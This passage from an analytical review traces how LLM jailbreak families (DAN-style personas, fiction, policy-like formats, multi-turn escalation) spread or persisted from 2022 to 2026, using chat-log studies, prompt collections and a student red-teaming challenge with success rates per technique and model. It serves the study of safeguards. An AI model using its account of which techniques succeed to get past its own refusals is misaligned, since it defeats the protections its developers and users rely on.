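The case for the social view is weaker after 2023, because it depends mostly on news reports and on guesses about people who no longer appear in the public record. A better test would be to follow several communities that use the same model before and after a major safety update. If hardening is the main cause, they should all drop the same families of jailbreak at about the same time. If the social view is right, they should keep different favourites, and the overall mix should change mainly when people move between communities.

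## The view that the old families persisted

The persistence view holds that most users never moved from one kind of jailbreak to another, the shift that the hardening, product and social views all try to explain. On this view, people have used personas, fiction and gradual persuasion side by side since ChatGPT's first weeks, and the familiar sequence mainly reflects when each one attracted attention.

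### A history of publicity

The usual chronology dates jailbreak methods by when someone named or promoted them, which does not show when people began using them. Screenshots made the grandma exploit famous in April 2023, Microsoft described Crescendo in April 2024, and HiddenLayer publicised Policy Puppetry in April 2025. But within about a week of ChatGPT's release, users had already cast it as an unrestricted AI in a play, told it to switch to an unsafe mode, and tried to persuade it after it refused.

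Recent jailbreaks also use the old techniques. Policy Puppetry includes role-play, one of the expert jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested contains a DAN-style character, and the hackers who posed to Claude and Gemini as security professionals relied on a made-up story.

Fiction is especially likely to persist as a jailbreak because many customers want it for its own sake. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh used a language model to sort 573,453 English conversations from the WildChat logs and found that 34% asked for fiction. A provider can train a model to treat the name DAN as a sign of a jailbreak with little effect on ordinary users, but treating every villain that way would make the model useless to novelists.

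Some services, such as Character.AI, are built around role-play with invented characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which draws on Reddit posts by Character.AI users, reports that they complained far more often about too little sexual behaviour from the characters than about too much. The service's filter could cut off a reply in the middle of a scene, and some users asked others how to jailbreak it. They were already role-playing when the filter intervened, so a settings-file prompt would have interrupted their story.

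New users may also rediscover old methods. In Grosse and Ebert's mid-2024 British survey, the people most likely to have tried to get past a refusal were those who had started using chatbots very recently and those who had used them longest. A newcomer in 2024 had not seen DAN stop working and might well have tried it first. But length of use did not reliably predict jailbreaking once the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

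The WildChat logs contain a clearer sign that fame can keep an old prompt in use. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if an automatic filter flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic. DAN had the most users of the seven prompts they counted, but it succeeded only 15.8% of the time, while five of the others succeeded more than 60% of the time. DAN's rate is low partly because people used it to get things like forbidden political opinions and sports predictions, which would count as failures if politely worded. But the difference is large enough to suggest that many people were pasting a famous prompt that rarely worked.

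This evidence is also a problem for the persistence view. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in their logs were exact copies of prompts circulating online. If publicity affects which prompts people paste, a method may gain users because it has become famous, and a record of which methods were publicized also partly shows which ones were used.

### Two million conversations

The largest study supporting persistence is *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, which Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian published in July 2025. They combined six public datasets containing 2,224,629 conversations. About 90% came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a website where visitors compare chatbots. The rest included conversations that people chose to share and others from two contests at the hacking conference DEF CON.

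Creo and colleagues wanted to know whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations. They analysed a sample of 103,981 conversations, using 12 measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a computer can compress the text. To compare two groups, they used Cliff's delta,

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

where *X* is the score of a conversation picked at random from one group and *Y* the score of one picked from the other. The result is 0 if neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 if the groups don't overlap at all. The researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

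Creo and colleagues made 36 comparisons between successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones and normal conversations, and 33 of the differences were negligible. The largest of the other three was in length, with an effect size of 0.20, which means that a successful jailbreak would be longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. None of the measures followed a power law, a pattern in which ever more extreme cases turn up in larger samples. The researchers took this as a sign that human jailbreakers run into a natural limit.

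The researchers then tracked the WildChat conversations month by month. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant, while the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 (δ = −0.217) and mostly stayed that way. They concluded that defences were improving while users were "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of normal conversation. If so, users did not respond to a stricter model by writing more elaborate attacks, contrary to a simple version of the hardening view.

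The conclusion depends heavily on how the study defines a jailbreak. The study counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic test rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if the test rated only the user's messages as toxic. The user's intention made no difference, so someone who asked outright for an obscene story and received it would count as a jailbreaker, while someone who used a DAN prompt to get politely worded instructions for a crime could count as a normal user.

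Of the user messages in WildChat that OpenAI's filter flagged as toxic, it classed 88.5% as sexual. Gupta and colleagues found that 67,744 of the 94,870 English conversations labelled toxic, or 71%, were requests for fiction. The toxic conversations in these logs are therefore mostly explicit storytelling, and many of the users who requested it may not have needed a jailbreak.

Two per cent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and the ten most active repeated nearly the same opening prompt about 85% of the time. One of them began almost the same scene thousands of times over several months. Steady averages in WildChat could partly reflect these users' habits, even if everyone else was changing methods.

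A constant level of complexity also doesn't show a constant mix of jailbreak families. If family *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of all jailbreaks and has an average complexity *c*ₖ, the overall average is

*C* = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *c*ₖ

When every family has about the same complexity, the shares can change completely without changing *C*. If half the readers at the library replaced their Professor Spoiler prompts with settings files of similar length and vocabulary, the averages would stay the same. The study's main result makes this problem more likely. If the 12 measures can hardly distinguish a jailbreak from an ordinary conversation, they probably can't distinguish a persona from a bedtime story.

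The dates of the data are another serious limitation. WildChat's first release covers April 2023 to April 2024. It begins four months after DAN appeared and ends less than three weeks after Microsoft described Crescendo. Pliny posted his template for GPT-4o two weeks after the data ends, and Policy Puppetry came a year after. The other datasets either lack dates or come from short events, so Creo and colleagues could not use them to extend the series. Their finding of stability therefore covers a period when, even according to the usual history, most people had not heard of the later methods.

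It is clearer that toxic replies fell than why they did. Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to a change in OpenAI's models, as do Zhao and colleagues, who point to an update on 27 June 2023. That update probably moved users to the version of GPT-3.5 dated 13 June. But when Shen and colleagues tested this version, it resisted their jailbreak prompts hardly any better than the March version. The replies may have become milder mainly when people asked for explicit stories without a jailbreak. WildChat's free GPT-4 service also closed from July to October because of its cost, which changed the mix of models in the logs just after the fall.

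### Forty-eight students in Rome

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, recorded the techniques themselves. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack a single model, Minerva-7B-instruct, which is small and trained on Italian and English text. The researchers later tested how well GPT-5 could detect the students' jailbreaks.

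The students worked on nine tasks:

- drawing out gender bias, ethnic bias or private information
- getting the model to invent facts or give information that could cause physical or other harm
- making it break an arbitrary rule, reveal a hidden word or disclose its system instructions

They produced 1,364 conversations averaging about three attacking messages each, and 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled each conversation by hand with every technique it contained, so the counts in the table overlap.

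| Type of technique | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Planting misleading or escalating content in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and disguise | 139 | 9.4% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
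| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The most common technique used alone was a harmless-sounding context, such as academic research, with 51 cases. Particular words or phrases known to trigger bad behaviour were second, with 41, and "incremental poisoning", which closely resembles multi-turn escalation, was third, with 36.

When students combined techniques, role-play became the most common, appearing 331 times. In 240 of those cases, the student cast the model as another AI, as DAN does. A claim that the model should ignore its earlier instructions appeared 244 times, and a harmless context 240 times. The students were therefore using personas, cover stories and gradual escalation in the same two-hour sessions, as the persistence view would predict.

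Prompts based on DAN itself succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%). Giarrusso and colleagues describe DAN as the most effective combination once they exclude the arbitrary-rule task, which was unusually easy. With only 22 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 53%. Incremental poisoning alone succeeded at a similar rate, in 12 of 36 cases, though some of those may have been attempts at the easy task. The DAN results show that an old prompt could still work, although students used it in fewer than 2% of the conversations.

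The choice of model also limits the result. Minerva sometimes produced forbidden material when students simply asked for it, and it lacks the layers of protection around a leading commercial chatbot. DAN's success in Rome suggests that old methods can still work on weakly protected models after stronger services have become resistant to them.

An organised challenge is also a poor guide to what people do at home. The researchers assigned the tasks, so a student might spend two hours trying to extract a hidden word that no ordinary user would care about. The participants were taking a course on AI and robotics and were allowed to test trigger strings from published research. People writing erotic fiction or looking for amusement might choose different methods. Because the challenge happened only once, it can show that several families coexisted but not whether any was becoming more or less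 common.

### Whether ordinary users adopted the later families

*WildTeaming at Scale* gives the most detailed account of techniques in real chats. The researchers collected 16,854 messages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations that OpenAI's filter had flagged and that also drew a harmful answer from a lightly protected model. They read about 200 messages themselves and identified 35 tactics. They then had GPT-4 label the whole set, allowing it to add new ones. It found 105,438 examples of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 types.

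The average message contained 6.3 tactics, close to the 6.6 in a sample of prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, so ordinary users were apparently combining about as many tactics as the people who wrote famous jailbreaks. GPT-4's count may be too high, because it included humour and content warnings, which someone writing a story might use without meaning to get past a safeguard. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that most users relied on one family of jailbreaks until the next replaced it.

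However, the researchers used only conversations with a single exchange, so they could not have found multi-turn escalation. About 41% of all WildChat conversations had more than one exchange and 3.7% had more than ten, so users had many opportunities to escalate, but nobody has counted how often they did. The researchers also did not break the tactics down by date.

Evidence from posts about ChatGPT is much thinner. *Interrogating AI* (January 2024), a study of playful uses, includes a few posts about trying to deceive the chatbot. Fourteen described asking it directly to drop its restrictions, often with DAN. Ten described changing the stated purpose of a request, and three changing its language. One user asked for text from a hypothetical version of ChatGPT with no content policy and received a hate letter. Several methods clearly coexisted, but the study appeared before the later families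 became well known.

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) labelled prompts by technique, using prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection and another study from 2023. The largest group, with 112 prompts, told the model to play a character. The next largest, with 38, told it to behave like a superior model. Although the paper was published in 2025, its prompts are too old to show whether personas still led that year.

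Hawkins and colleagues did find that the families in those collections had much in common. A detector they trained on every type of jailbreak except character role-play caught 96% of role-play prompts. When they repeated the test with prompts that made an ethical argument for breaking the rules, it caught 92%. Piet and colleagues found that universal jailbreaks changed slowly during 2023, although their study excluded multi-turn attacks.

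No published study appears to classify real chats or forum posts by technique and date for all of 2022 to 2026, or even from 2024 onwards. The main sources have different gaps.

| Evidence | Period | Techniques identified | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' posted prompts | December 2022 to December 2023 | Groups of prompts with similar wording | Ends before the later families became known |
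| Zhao and colleagues' chat logs | April 2023 to April 2024 | Seven well-known prompts | No trend for each prompt |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | Logs available by June 2024 | 5,688 types of tactic | No dates or multi-turn conversations |
| Grosse and Ebert's survey | June and July 2024 | None | Counts attempts of any kind |
| Giarrusso and colleagues' challenge | One event, published in 2025 | Seven broad types | Students with assigned tasks |

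It is therefore unknown how many ordinary users adopted policy-like formats or deliberate escalation. Publicity probably did more to spread policy-like formats than escalation. Most people would need to see an example before writing a prompt that imitates a settings file, but someone who meets a refusal and tries again more gently is already close to gradual persuasion without being taught.

### Persistence and dominance

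Supporters of the usual history can accept nearly all this evidence and still reply that an old family may survive after it stops being the most common. Suppose users post 1,000 jailbreaks one year, including 600 personas, and 3,000 the next, including 900 personas and 1,500 policy-like prompts. The number of personas has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 60% to 30%, and policy-like prompts are now the most common.

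Jailbreaks that combine techniques make the families harder to compare. In the Rome challenge, impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of conversations and conflicting goals in 46%, with many conversations counted under both. Counting each conversation only under its main technique could have changed the ranking. A persona can also remain as just one part of a jailbreak from another family.

This reply shows that the usual sequence could be true, but its supporters also need evidence that each kind's share of jailbreaks changed. Even in the best-documented decline, that of DAN's cluster in late 2023, people abandoned only one persona while other role-plays were still spreading.

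## Do the dates of updates, limits and new features match the shifts?

The last new prompt in DAN's main cluster can be dated, as can many of the safeguards, features and publications that might explain the cluster's decline. Comparing the dates can rule out events that came too late to have caused the decline, but a close match doesn't prove that an event caused it.

### What each view predicts

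If hardening explains the shifts, a family of jailbreaks should decline after a provider adds a safeguard that works against it, and the decline should begin on the model that has the safeguard. Use of that family on unprotected models should continue as before. The safeguard must also affect that family more than the others. If it blocks every kind of jailbreak equally well, fewer attempts will succeed, but each family's share may stay the same.

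If the product view is right, a new form of jailbreak should spread after a company launches a feature or changes a limit, even if the safeguards stay the same. It should spread only on services that have the feature or the new limit.

If the social view is right, the change should come after users move between platforms or after a publication. It should also reach many models at once, because people who read the same forum try the same prompts on whichever chatbot they use.

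If the persistence view is right, each family's share should stay about the same when researchers count the same sources throughout. Piet and colleagues found that the leading prompt on Jailbreak Chat changed more than once, but this doesn't refute the view, because one persona prompt may have replaced another.

Some results would fit two views. Suppose OpenAI made GPT-4 resist DAN, and forum users then stopped recommending DAN for any model. The safeguard would have caused the decline, but DAN use would fall at the same time on models with and without the safeguard, as the social view predicts.

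### The end of DAN's main cluster

The last prompt in Shen and colleagues' Basic cluster dates from 11 October 2023. The version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of their jailbreaks dates from 6 November, so it cannot have caused the cluster to stop, though it may have discouraged people from reviving those prompts. OpenAI could have tried the same safeguard earlier on the ChatGPT website, but Shen and colleagues tested only the versions for developers, so their results can't show whether it did. They call continued patching only a potential reason for the cluster's end.

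The timing is no better for most of the other large clusters. Six of the 11, including Basic, gained their last prompt before 6 November. The closest match is the Advanced cluster, which gained its last prompt nine days after the update.

| Possible cause of DAN's decline | Date in 2023 | Time from the last Basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model update | 27 June | 106 days before |
| Custom instructions for paying users | 20 July | 83 days before |
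| Websites become the main source of jailbreaks | September | 11 to 40 days before |
| New version of GPT-3.5 | 6 November | 26 days after |

The June update came early enough to contribute, but it seems to have affected GPT-4 much more than GPT-3.5. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of both models on 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. When the researchers added AIM, a persona prompt that then had the most votes on Jailbreak Chat, the share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 78% in March to 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's share fell from 100% to 96%.

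If the hardening view is right, people should therefore have given up AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian") on GPT-4 first. Posted prompts could hardly have shown this, because fewer than 3% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were for GPT-4. One of Shen and colleagues' large clusters, whose leading keywords include "aim" and "niccolo", was still gaining prompts on 7 December.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI weakened AIM on purpose. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but they also found that the model had become worse at following instructions in general. The March version followed an instruction not to apologise or mention being an AI on 74% of the sensitive questions, and the June version on 19%. DAN Heavy depended on an instruction of this kind, and a model that follows such instructions less reliably is harder to jailbreak in this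 way even if nobody has tried to make it safer.

Two sets of tests differ on when GPT-3.5 became more resistant. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak success rates barely changed in June and collapsed in November. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) reports a steadier decline for hand-written jailbreaks on the same three versions, from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. Different prompts, questions or grading could explain the gap. If the steadier decline is closer to what DAN users experienced, the June update may have helped reduce their interest, but only slowly, since they kept posting new versions for more than three months.

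Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was blocking DAN prompts even earlier. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, published in May 2023, found that newer versions of DAN succeeded more often than older ones, and attributed this to OpenAI recognising and banning the old patterns. But the older prompts may always have been weaker, because later writers kept adding techniques. Running every version against a single early model would show which explanation is right. The newest version succeeded in all 200 attempts, so DAN users that spring had little reason to switch to another kind of jailbreak.

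The move to websites fits the date best. If DAN's maintainers mostly used Reddit and Discord, the cluster could have ended as attention moved to FlowGPT and its role-plays. Several of Shen and colleagues' sources had also stopped supplying prompts by then. Jailbreak Chat's last prompts date from May and those of AIPRM, another prompt-sharing website, from June. One Discord server supplied nothing after April and two others nothing after September. These five sources had provided 214 of the 1,405 jailbreaks, or 15%. Without them, the researchers had fewer places to find new DAN prompts.

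The exact date may also mean little, because the cluster was small. Only 39 accounts posted Basic prompts over 276 days. If each account posted once, a new prompt appeared about once a week on average. If prompts arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, the chance of seeing none for *t* days is

e^(−λ*t*)

At an average of one prompt a week, the chance of a 26-day gap before the November update is about 2%. But interest had probably slowed by the autumn, and at one prompt a month the chance is 42%. Even at the slower rate, the chance of a gap lasting until 25 December, when the researchers stopped collecting from Discord, is only about 8%. The cluster had therefore probably slowed considerably, but the 11 October date doesn't reliably show when the slowdown began.

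People also kept writing prompts about DAN. Another large cluster with "dan" as its first keyword gained prompts until 20 October, and the Fictional cluster, which has the same first keyword, gained them until 29 November. Because Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by wording, a user who rewrote a DAN prompt thoroughly could have moved it out of the Basic cluster. If OpenAI was blocking familiar wording, users had a good reason to do this, and hardening could have ended the Basic cluster while people kept using DAN prompts with different wording.

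### The later families

The same comparison is harder for the later families because the dates of their first use are uncertain. Public records may well contain the missing information for cells marked "not researched".

| Family | First dated trace among users | Nearest safeguard change | Nearest interface change | Nearest publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-like formats | 13 May 2024, Pliny's template; 16 February 2023 if the Guidelines cluster counts | 2024, OpenAI's instruction hierarchy; month not researched | 13 May 2024, release of GPT-4o | 24 April 2025, "Policy Puppetry" |
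| Multi-turn escalation | Not researched; Jailbreak Chat listed multi-turn jailbreaks in 2023 | By 11 April 2024, Microsoft's updates | 1 June 2023, Bing Chat's 30-turn cap | April 2024, Crescendo |
| Attacks on reasoning models | Not researched | December 2024, deliberative alignment | September 2024, o1 shows a summary of its reasoning | 2026, study of forged reasoning; earlier papers not researched |

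Prompts in the Guidelines cluster tell the chatbot to discard its existing instructions and follow new guidelines. They resemble a policy in content, though not necessarily in layout. If they count as an early form of the policy-like format, users were supplying their own rules before OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy and more than a year before Pliny's template. That would weaken the idea that users began to imitate official text only after developers had trained models to rank instructions.

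Pliny had only about four hours to respond to GPT-4o's release, so the launch probably didn't inspire the template's design. HiddenLayer publicised Policy Puppetry 11 months later, too late to explain the first use of such formats, although the publicity could have spread them.

Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn jailbreaks when they cleaned the Jailbreak Chat data, so the site must have listed some in 2023, before Microsoft described Crescendo. These may have been prompts that set the scene in one message and made the request in another, without escalating gradually. Bing's looser cap is unlikely to explain them, because Jailbreak Chat collected prompts for ChatGPT.

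Microsoft described Crescendo and announced defences against it in the same month, so any later change in users' behaviour could be a response to either. The defences applied to Microsoft's own products, and *Automating Deception* (2025) still found that earlier turns in a conversation made OpenAI's GPT models easier to jailbreak.

Attacks on a model's reasoning could only appear after reasoning models did, so their timing is bound to fit the product view. But OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment only three months after o1, so an attack from 2025 could be a response to the new safeguard or to the reasoning that users could now see.

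*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) gives a similar order of techniques, from commands to ignore earlier instructions to format tricks and then multi-turn attacks. It cites research papers for these steps but doesn't date their use, so the order may reflect when researchers studied the techniques rather than when users adopted them. It also argues that individual jailbreaks become less effective as companies update their models, while the underlying weakness remains. If so, the hardening view could be right about individual prompts and the persistence view about families of jailbreaks.

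### Limits of the dates

People can keep using a prompt long after it is posted. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Thousands of people could paste such a prompt without adding anything to the collection, so the last new post in a cluster shows only when people stopped writing variants. They may have kept using the old ones for months afterward.

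Many safeguard changes are also missing from the public record. Chen and colleagues complained that outsiders could not tell when or how OpenAI updated its models. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) tried to get round this by repeating a set of attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, all but one of the attacks became less successful over time, while the results for GPT-4 were steadier. Success rates on GPT-3.5 still fluctuated slightly after the test moved to a version with a fixed name. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have kept changing that version, but small fluctuations could also be due to chance. An unannounced safeguard change may therefore be closer in date to a shift in jailbreaks than any announced one.

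Announced changes often arrive together. In November 2023 OpenAI released the more resistant version of GPT-3.5 and launched custom GPTs, and the context window for ChatGPT Plus subscribers reached 32,000 tokens. If persona prompts had become rarer in December, the cause could have been the model's greater resistance, users storing the prompts in custom GPTs, or the prompts lasting longer in a conversation. Zhao and colleagues report a clearer case, a fall in toxic replies after June 2023, but it shows a change in what the chatbot wrote rather than in which jailbreaks people chose.

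### A comparison that could separate the causes

To separate the causes, researchers would have to follow one family on hardened and unhardened models that people use through the same interface. Suppose the library has a northern and a southern branch with identical chat windows, and adds a safeguard against personas only in the north. Personas then fall from 50% to 20% of jailbreaks in the north, and from 50% to 40% in the south. The effect of the safeguard is the difference between the two changes:

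(20 − 50) − (40 − 50) = −20 percentage points

The ten points that both branches lost must have another cause, such as a newspaper article that made a different jailbreak famous. If the persistence view were right, the southern share should have stayed near 50%. To test the product view, the library could also double the message limit for a random half of the readers at each branch.

A website came close to this arrangement in 2023. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million of the site's conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August. Some of the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, had extensive safety training, while others, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, had little or none. In one part of the site, users talked to two anonymous models that the site picked at random, so they couldn't begin with a jailbreak suited to a particular model.

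| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Successes | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 | 95 |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 2,112 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 30 |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 6 |

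Zheng and colleagues counted an attempt whenever OpenAI's filter flagged something the user wrote, and a success whenever it flagged something the model wrote, so the figures include plain requests for obscene stories. But the models also differed when the researchers gave them the same 50 jailbreak conversations. Llama 2 failed in 16% of them and Claude 2 in 18%, compared with 66% for a version of Vicuna and 74% for Alpaca.

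Users did not clearly avoid the hardened models. About 5% of conversations with GPT-4 contained an attempt, compared with 3% for Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and 23% for Vicuna-33B. In other parts of the site people could choose their model, so those with forbidden requests may have sought out one that answered them. Automated scripts may also have sent some of the messages, since Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts. Either would distort a comparison of families, so the random pairs are the most useful part of the data.

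Nobody has sorted these attempts by family. According to *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, the released conversations have no dates, so sorting them still wouldn't allow a comparison of attempts before and after an update. There are also few attempts on the hardened models. GPT-3.5's 175 attempts, divided among five months and four families, would average about nine per group.

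A later release of the WildChat logs has dates and covers a much longer period. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), it runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and includes conversations with GPT-3.5, several versions of GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. It therefore spans GPT-4o's release and the publication of Crescendo and Policy Puppetry. But the public version leaves out the conversations that a filter flagged as toxic, which would include many of the jailbreaks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that 1.54 million conversations were removed, about a third of the total.

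Researchers would need the full version, and would still have to deal with unusual traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and used only data from before September 2024. That cutoff is sensible, but it would exclude Policy Puppetry and every conversation with o1. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini account for 90% of the public conversations. Since all the models are OpenAI's, the logs contain no unhardened model to compare against.
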